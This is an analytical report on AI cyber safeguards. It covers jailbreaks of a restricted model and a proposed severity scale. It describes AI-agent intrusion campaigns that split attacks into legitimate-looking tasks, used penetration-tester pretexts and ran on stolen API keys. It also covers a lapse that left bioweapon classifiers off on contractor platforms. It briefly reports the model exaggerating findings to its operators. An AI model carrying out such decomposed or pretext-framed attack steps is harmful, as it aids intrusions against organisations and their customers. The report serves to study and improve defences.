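None of these four categories appeared in the launch announcement. Anthropic wrote there that the classifiers covered exploitation and "offensive cyber tasks in a broader sense", and gave a few examples of hacking skills. It also wrote that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tests shown in the announcement. In the system card, Anthropic added that the blocks included dual-use activities. It did not explain in either document that it meant to allow the discovery of flaws that other models could find. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would be "blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks".

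Someone who had read only this material could reasonably have counted any successful search for software flaws as a breach. Anthropic's answer, that the behaviour was within the safety margin, relied on distinctions it spelled out only later. The delay doesn't mean that Anthropic invented them to excuse the finding, since on 12 June it was already comparing Fable 5's output with that of other public models. But the launch announcement had used a different comparison. It had explained uplift as help that people couldn't get from other sources, with search engines as its example.

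In the system card, Anthropic made another comparison, concluding that Fable 5 gave no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently fired during its tests. In ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns of work. Whether Fable 5 gave uplift therefore depends partly on how useful those turns would have been to an attacker.

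The system card also disclosed bypasses that look at least as serious as Amazon's. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete long one. Trajectory Labs, a company, spent five days adapting an earlier method and then used a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected. The existence of a bypass therefore doesn't by itself explain why officials acted on 12 June.

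Most of the pre-launch testers had received plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic described it, was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. Such a request tests whether the classifier can recognise dangerous help when the user sounds like a defender, which the offensive tasks tested poorly.

### Different scenarios for the same finding

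Anthropic's scenario was an attacker who breaks the safeguards to get something unavailable elsewhere, so its baseline was the other models on the market. It ran the tasks from Amazon's report on weaker models and found that several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By this standard, the uplift was close to zero.

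Anthropic's first statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code. Its July list includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, regardless of what other models can do. Defenders often need a short demonstration that a flaw is real to convince a software maker to act, and such a demonstration differs from a working attack tool. Still, describing the whole finding as routine defensive work understates how close the exploit code came to what Anthropic itself says Fable 5 should block.

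The government only partly explained its reasoning. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. That suggests the administration used a different baseline, the ability of the model behind the safeguards. If a simple request gets through and the model finds a minor flaw, a better request might lead it to find a major one. Haiku 4.5's ability to find the minor flaw would then offer little reassurance, because Haiku 4.5 has no Mythos-level skills to unlock.

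This worry is reasonable, but the Amazon report only weakly supports it. Anthropic found that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's response may have mattered as much as the report itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident", and that officials would not have acted if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

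Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and saw no attacker in it. She said that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask and that the model had done what it was supposed to do. She argued that defenders won't be able to keep up with attackers if models can't help in this way. Her baseline was a defender without the model. She is only one expert, and her argument is incomplete because an attacker could ask the same questions. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is needed to show that the answers would have been of little use to an attacker.

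How much protection the new classifier adds depends on the baseline. When it blocks Amazon's technique, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For the flaws in the report, then, the classifier mostly changes which model answers. It adds real protection only if the technique could also have made Fable 5 produce something that Opus 4.8 cannot. The government's scenario assumed it could, and Anthropic built the classifier for that scenario while maintaining that the report contained no evidence of it.

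CNAS treated the severity as unresolved and focused on the missing procedure. It proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models across the industry, and choose a response to match its severity, from a patch to identity checks or a shutdown. The June order came before Anthropic had finished comparing its model with others. Under the CNAS proposal, government staff would make that comparison before anyone chose a remedy.

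### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, people used the word "jailbreak" for very different things. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), wrote that users had bypassed the restriction, without grading how much they had gained. Anthropic's July post included an early draft of a common measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

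The score depends on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Help that speeds up experts scores higher than help only a novice needs.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
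- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find gets zero.

The scorer adds the four numbers and converts the total into a level. Reviewers can raise that level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is possible soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scorer stops immediately and rates the finding CJS-0.

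Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by the same amount. If that amount is three, scores of 3 and 2 stand for factors of 27 and 9. Their product is 243, or 3 to the power of 5, so adding the points has the same effect as multiplying the dangers. Capability gain needs a special rule because a zero on this scale adds no danger but leaves the rest of the total unchanged. Without the rule, a famous, easy and useless trick could still score highly. The weakness of this method is that it assumes a point is worth the same on every axis, and the draft gives no evidence for that.

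Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used by a great deal of Java software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find this flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If someone got the same output from a jailbroken model today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

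This is a fair way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but like any moving baseline, it allows risk creep. Each new model on the market, including Anthropic's own, lowers the score of the next jailbreak.

The special rule for zero also makes the score depend heavily on one judgement. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic described it, was to ask a model to fix flaws in some code. This is easy to think of and takes little skill, so it would probably score highly on discoverability and fairly well on ease. Those scores count only if the capability gain is above zero. Anthropic's tests suggest that it is zero, but a scorer who shares the government's worry might give it a point, and the other scores would then count in full. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it might have made clear to both sides that they were arguing about the baseline.

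Who does the scoring therefore matters, and the draft doesn't specify this. Researchers can submit jailbreaks through a reporting programme, but Anthropic reviews them, and a developer has an interest in a low score when a high one could take its product off the market. The CNAS proposal would give the scoring to government bodies, which could also test competing companies' models. But a government scorer might not be neutral either, given what Axios describes as a long-running battle between the administration and Anthropic. Publishing the tests behind a score, including which other models the scorer tried, would help regardless of who does the scoring.

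CNAS also suggested its own four axes. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale doesn't score depth separately, even though its own system card reports that UK testers got single answers within hours but couldn't reliably get complete attacks after days.

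### How harmless pieces can combine

A scale that scores one technique at a time can miss an attack made from several harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, describes examples from about 74 hours of testing by Trajectory Labs. The testers could not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. But in ten sessions they split the task into requests that the rules allow, such as a fix and a test for it, a worked example of a documented feature, or an explanation of a type of flaw. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall objective.

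In four of the ten sessions, the testers got a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. In three of these, the weaker model assembled the attack from material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which used Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that joined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

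Anthropic's draft allows reviewers to raise the rating of jailbreaks that become worse when combined with other known ones. That rule would help little here, because the individual requests were permitted uses rather than jailbreaks, and nobody would have reported them. Anthropic plays down the result, arguing that every successful approach took a lot of manual work and that weaker models could probably have produced comparable material without help. That is plausible for well-known flaws like the ones in this test. It would be less reassuring for a new flaw, where the stronger model might supply pieces an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

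The Fable 5.1 system card, published on 1 September, used the same four axes. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. It described a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, easy to weaponise and universal, on a model that offers high uplift. This finding doesn't rule out jailbreaks one severity level lower.

### The cost to defenders, and the looser rules that followed

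Security researchers began to complain soon after the launch. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that they were frustrated that simple tasks such as code analysis set off the filters, which they believed reacted to keywords. One of Anthropic's outside testers, 10a Labs, found that the classifiers also recognised the wider pattern of an attack once enough parts of it had appeared. Both could be true, because classifiers that recognise real attacks can still have a threshold so low that they block ordinary work.

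The blogger thezvi defended the strict setting in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without it, and users would have been getting answers from Opus 4.8 all of the time instead of about 5% of the time. This argument is good for most users but weaker for people who work in security. The 5% is an average over all users, and someone who reviews code for flaws all day will be blocked far more often than someone who writes marketing copy. The classifier added on 1 July made this worse by blocking more harmless coding requests.

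The safeguards also disrupted some work unrelated to security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two are the same model, and paddo attributes the difference to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks with no cyber content.

Anthropic also made a major change to the rules with Fable 5.1 by allowing every user to look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write. It continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software, because people who search there are more often attackers without access to the source code. A classifier can usually detect which of the two a user has supplied, so this rule is much easier to apply than one that depends on what other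 models could find. The rule is still imperfect because attackers can also read the source code of open-source software.

As a result, most of what Amazon's researchers did in June became permitted less than three months later, on a more capable model. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 allows some inputs that demonstrate a flaw, as long as they are not working exploits. No public evidence suggests that source-code searches had become less useful to attackers over the summer. The change supports Moussouris's view of the original finding and makes the suspension look hard to justify by that finding alone.

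Anthropic also reported fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, although it kept a wide margin and the new model still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as before. If both are true, nearly all the requests that were no longer blocked must have posed little danger or been blocked by mistake before. That is possible given the wide margin at launch, but the 55% figure doesn't show it, because a weaker classifier would also block fewer requests.

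A more precise classifier does little to help penetration testers and others whose work falls in the high-risk category, because their requests look like attacks. Anthropic instead checks who is making the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with a legitimate use in cybersecurity can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through an expanded verification programme. In June, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 for this work.

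## Intrusion campaigns run with AI agents

The dispute over Fable 5 was about finding and exploiting software flaws, which is also the main focus of Anthropic's cyber categories. Yet the intrusions Anthropic has investigated relied mostly on stolen passwords, deceptive messages and familiar weaknesses. AI agents helped at nearly every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting the stolen files. A safeguard that detected only new exploits would miss most of this activity.

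### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's model Claude write and run software. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

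A human operator entered a target. A program the group had built then divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The program kept track of the whole attack, while each agent received only a job that looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences.

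In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target's system, writing an attack and using it. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. The 80 to 90% figure therefore refers only to labour. People kept control of the campaign by choosing the targets, deciding when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and approving what to steal.

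Flaws played a part in this campaign, but the group mostly used open-source tools that penetration testers also use, and coordinated them with its own software. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

The campaign, GTG-1002, was also unusual in using Claude to move between machines inside a network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 of them (6.5%) had used Claude this way, while 69% had used it to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Counting attack techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. It used 30, against a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more.

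### Where the agents worked

By the time of Anthropic's September 2026 report, more kinds of attacker were working this way. The Russian espionage operation GTG-20006, which public reporting links to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, used AI throughout. So did suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

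| Stage | GTG-20006 | ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Identifying email and remote-access systems, building lists of targets | Searching apps, code and websites for exposed passwords and keys |
| First access | Setting up phishing sites and sending the messages | Testing stolen credentials in bulk |
| Movement inside the network | Running commands and collecting more credentials | Making sense of unfamiliar systems, using one credential to get others |
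| Keeping access | Registering the group's devices on victims' accounts, rebuilding detected malware | Creating new credentials that outlast a password change |
| Theft | Extracting and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of data | Copying databases, including those of the victims' customers |

GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole a drone maker's software and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modified it until they no longer did. Detection used to slow attackers down because they had to build new tools. Anthropic argues that this loop of testing and modification could shift the burden to defenders.

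The ShinyHunters affiliates were less selective. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a third case, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

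In a similar case reported by Google, an attacker who had broken into a cloud environment used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to a column by the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026).

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Cheaper attacks can still add a lot of harm. In an invented example, robbing a small company brings in $5,000 but takes $20,000 of skilled labour, so nobody does it. If agents cut the cost to $2,000, robbing any such company becomes profitable, though each theft is no worse than before. A scenario that covers only the severity of one attack would leave out this change.

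### How much new flaws matter

Anthropic concludes that AI adds more risk across the whole chain of an attack than through the mass production of exploits, but two of its own cases complicate this. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and found several previously unknown ones. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen further candidate flaws in a month. In the other, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and got into at least four sites with it.

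Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. That may be true of the general methods, but the WordPress flaw was new, and the hacktivist typically got in through it. A scenario about new flaws therefore describes a real danger, but it covers only a small part of what attackers do.

AI-assisted discovery has produced many more known flaws without a matching rise in exploited ones. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. The ratio for the first half of 2025 was 1.9%, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Garrity also found 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, of which attackers had exploited 14,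 or 1.3%.

Exploitation is rising even though the percentage is falling. Compared with the previous six months, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Other counts show faster growth. Cisco's Talos unit found a 37% rise over a year in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). The companies count differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but all of them show an increase.

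VulnCheck's figures also provide little information about the attacks in the table above. They count flaws rather than victims, and they omit intrusions in which someone logs in with a stolen password. The 1,061 AI-discovered flaws come from public disclosures, so they would not include flaws that attackers found and kept secret. Garrity adds that evidence of exploitation often emerges months or years after a flaw becomes public. The figures are decent evidence against a sudden surge in AI-made exploits by mid-2026, but they can't rule out a large increase in ordinary intrusions.

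### What a scenario about new flaws leaves out

The harm in these campaigns was spread over many steps that legitimate users also take. Administrators, for example, list the machines on a network, test passwords and export databases. A classifier that judges one request at a time has little evidence to distinguish attackers from legitimate users, as the testers who split up an exploit for Fable 5.1 also found.

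The sequence of steps is more revealing than any single step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each of eight steps is twice as common among attackers as among other users. Seeing one step raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 0.2%, while seeing all eight raises it to about 20%, if each step counts as independent evidence. Even then, about four of every five such accounts would be legitimate, and many would probably belong to security testers with permission to take all eight steps, which is what GTG-1002 pretended to be.

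The attackers also didn't need the newest models. In all the cyber cases in the September report, they used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing its ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period the report covers (December 2025 to August 2026). One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. For the other attackers, the older models were good enough, so stricter safeguards on Fable 5 alone would not have stopped them.

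Many of the attackers were also hard to identify because they used other people's access. An API key is a string of characters that lets a company's software use a model, with the use billed to the company. ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. The thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself.

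A stolen key undermines several safeguards in ways that a scenario misses if it assumes the actor signs up for their own account. Most of the account's history comes from an innocent company, so a suspicious sequence is harder to spot. Closing the account cuts off the victim, while the attacker moves to another key. Identity checks fail for the same reason as with a shared reseller account. A key stolen from an approved security company might also give the thief abilities that Anthropic withholds from ordinary users.

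### How far to trust developers' case reports

Nearly all the information about these cases comes from Anthropic, which chose which ones to publish. The company says they are the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse". They show what attackers can do with a model, but not how often they do it. The sample of 832 accounts is broader, but Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. Neither the cases nor the sample includes attackers Anthropic never noticed.

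A developer also sees only what happens on its own platform. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged this but still thought the campaign probably reflected how attackers used other leading models. Google's case partly supports this view. But if an attacker plans with Claude and breaks in with a downloaded model, Anthropic may see only the planning and underestimate the harm. It may also overestimate its model's importance if it can't see which other tools the attacker used.

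The estimates of uplift are weaker evidence than the descriptions of the campaigns. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and writes that a year earlier these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. That is plausible for someone who attacks dozens of organisations alone, but the estimates lack a comparison group like the internet-only participants in the biology trials.

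Anthropic's risk scores have a similar problem. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They concede better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also depends partly on Claude's own rating of each attacker's skill.

Security companies can provide some independent evidence. Rapid7 uncovered a phishing campaign against cryptocurrency users that targeted nearly 900,000 phone numbers, and found that the attackers had built their tools with AI coding assistants, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Operation ASTERIX Targets Crypto Users in Sophisticated Phishing Campaign* (2026). This confirms that attackers outside Anthropic's reports use AI, but it doesn't show how much AI helps them.

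### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The AI tool known to have played a part belonged to Binance.

*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and got him to download malicious code as an "assignment". On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. Nine days later, they started the theft from one of those machines,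 using credentials from the other.

People disagreed about how much AI had mattered. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, telling Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now." Lee thought it likely that the attackers had used AI hacking tools, but he wrote the day before Binance published its findings and acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the only novelty was the use of the victim's AI, and that the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials were all classic methods that didn't require a model.

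Segal's reading fits Binance's timeline better, but the hackers may still have used AI of their own, since a model may speed up steps that don't require one. It's also unclear how much the internal tool contributed. The hackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached his colleagues without the tool. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes Binance as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques, without ranking them.

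This case still needs a different threat scenario. The hackers didn't need an account with an AI company or a jailbreak, because they could act as an employee of a company that had already given the tool access to its systems. Such requests could look like a paying customer's ordinary work to the company that supplied the model. The customer is better placed than the supplier to prevent this kind of misuse, because it can limit what the tool can reach and require a second person to approve sensitive actions. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

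## Contractor platforms left outside the bioweapon filters

The Binance hackers reached an AI tool through the company's staff. Anthropic had a similar weak point in the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and judge its answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its second risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from all its models. It had overlooked the platforms in its first report, in February.

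### One setting, two safeguards

Developers train models partly on human feedback. According to Anthropic's *model training notice*, reviewers judge several of the model's answers to a prompt on qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to Claude through the feedback platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers, so they could have asked about a pathogen.

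Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic now says that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning the individuals and small groups in its scenario for known weapons. It also thinks that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A job as a red-teamer would have been enough to get access to a platform without the bioweapon filters.

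The cause was a single software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use but that also applied to the contractors' traffic. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

There can be good reasons to turn off blocking. For example, a red-teamer testing what the model itself will refuse learns little if a classifier blocks the request first. But this doesn't justify turning off logging, which can continue without blocking. With logging on, flags would have accumulated, and someone reading them would probably have asked why the system had blocked none of the conversations. The contractors were unlikely to report the fault, because people complain when a filter blocks too much, as they did with Fable 5, but have little reason to complain when it blocks nothing.

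Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), allowed for the failure of any one safeguard. It had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and detection of jailbreaks. Where a partner needed looser safeguards, careful vetting was supposed to compensate. On the contractor platforms, these layers failed together. One setting removed both the blocking and the flags, the vetting was too weak to compensate, and jailbreak detection did not help because nobody needed a jailbreak.

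### The search through the old conversations

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent on the platforms during those eleven months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither.

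Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence that no novice spent weeks openly getting help with a weapon. In its February report, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would give a search many chances to find them. If Sonnet 5 missed half of all harmful conversations, and each miss was independent, a person who held ten of them would escape notice about once in a thousand times. The search also found hundreds of red-teaming transcripts, so it could at least detect direct requests for dangerous content.

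It is much weaker evidence about brief or disguised requests. With the same invented miss rate, a person who held one harmful conversation would go undetected half the time. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a single exchange could matter a lot because someone may be stuck on only one step. Anthropic had conceded in February that it could not be confident about this, since a person might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. The misses would also not be independent if someone presented every question as ordinary research, as the virologists in Anthropic's September cases did.

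Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Sonnet 5 missed. Detectors differ in what they find. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds, and reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Searching the contractor transcripts again with a different detector would therefore be more useful than repeating the same search.

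The handling of the red-teaming transcripts is the least convincing part of the review. Anthropic itself named a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to gain access. An attacker with that job would have asked for dangerous content as part of the work, and the conversations would have been among the 378 transcripts, of which staff read 30. If five of the 378 had been an attacker's, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. It might not have shown whether any were an attacker's, because a malicious request can look just like an assigned one, but comparing the transcripts with each person's assignments would have helped.

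The search was also limited to transcripts Anthropic had kept. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes the search as a review of "retained transcripts". If such a search finds misuse months later, the user has had the answers all that time.

### The contractors who obtained a key

In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key and used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, a highly capable model that Anthropic had held back from general release. They had access to it for about two weeks, with no blocking biological classifiers in place.

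Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and it took an outside tip to expose it. The contractors did not get any customer data or the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy). thezvi thinks they are unlikely to have used the key for weapons work and worries more about distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers.

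The incident is also relevant to the larger gap because at least a few contractors were interested enough in the models to break the rules for them. That weakens the argument that 50,000 reviewers posed little danger because they were doing a routine job and had no interest in anything else.

### What the February report left out

When Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" in February, the gap was already about nine months old. The report listed eight ways in which an attacker might get sustained help from a model, with one of them redacted. In the seven that Anthropic published, the attacker

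- uses a publicly known jailbreak,
- discovers a private one,
- gets one from somebody else, for example on the black market,
- exploits an exemption meant for a trusted customer,
- steals the model,
- uses a copy that somebody else has stolen, or
- asks innocent-looking questions that the classifiers let through.

In all of these scenarios, the attacker has to get past the classifiers, use an exemption that Anthropic granted on purpose, or find a stolen copy of the model. None of them involves a person who takes a contracting job and gets access to the model without classifiers.

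Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would treat a period without working classifiers as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, only worse, and that it expected such periods to be rare. It had earlier estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. People on the contractor platforms had access without the bioweapon filters every day for eleven months, which by Anthropic's comparison is worse than having a jailbreak.

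The report also counted the people Anthropic had deliberately exempted from the classifiers. The largest commercial exemption covered up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. In November 2025, Anthropic tightened the rules for large organisations, exempting only the individual employees who needed it instead of everyone. Meanwhile, about 50,000 people were exempt by accident, five times the maximum at that company.

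The standard Anthropic measured itself against may have made contractors easier to overlook. It requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through their "usage of product surfaces" or through theft of the model. A feedback platform isn't a product, and a contractor who logs in to it isn't stealing anything, so even a careful analyst could apply the standard without considering contractors.

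In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it changed the report's rating from very low to low. The correction was right even though the review had found no clear misuse. The original rating relied on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards would keep small groups from getting sustained help, but the main safeguard was switched off for 50,000 people. The size of the change is hard to judge because, as thezvi points out, the labels don't seem to have strict definitions. Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which alone would justify a less confident rating.

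### An inventory of access paths

Anthropic already had a test that could have caught the problem if it had included the contractor platforms. According to the February report, Anthropic regularly sent identical prompts to its models through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three.

An inventory of access paths is a list of every route by which a person can reach a model, with the users, the vetting and the safeguards on each. For February 2026, using the figures Anthropic has since disclosed, part of it would have looked like this:

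| Access path | Users | Who vetted them | Blocking biological classifiers | Covered in the February report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services, including Amazon's and Google's clouds | General public and businesses | No special vetting for standard access | On | Yes |
| Life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic | Off for exempt users | Yes |
| Claude Gov, on classified US networks | People with Secret or Top Secret clearance | US government | Not required | Yes |
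| Other exemptions | A few hundred | Anthropic | Off | Yes |
| Human-feedback platforms | About 50,000 | Outside vendors | Off | No |

Anyone who saw the last row would have wanted to know why so many people with so little vetting had no classifiers. But a list drawn up from design documents could easily have been wrong. That row might have been marked "on", since Anthropic had not realised the classifiers were off. The list has to be checked against what the systems actually do.

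A company can find access paths missing from its inventory by counting the requests that reach each model, sorting them by origin, and matching them to the inventory's rows. Any traffic that matches no row came through a missing path. The contractor platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so this check would probably have caught them.

The company can then test each path from the user's side. A tester logs in as an ordinary contractor, sends a harmless test prompt that the classifier is supposed to block, and checks whether the system blocks it and whether the attempt appears in the log. On the feedback platforms, both checks would have failed on the first try. The company has to repeat the test because any later software change could switch the safeguards off again.

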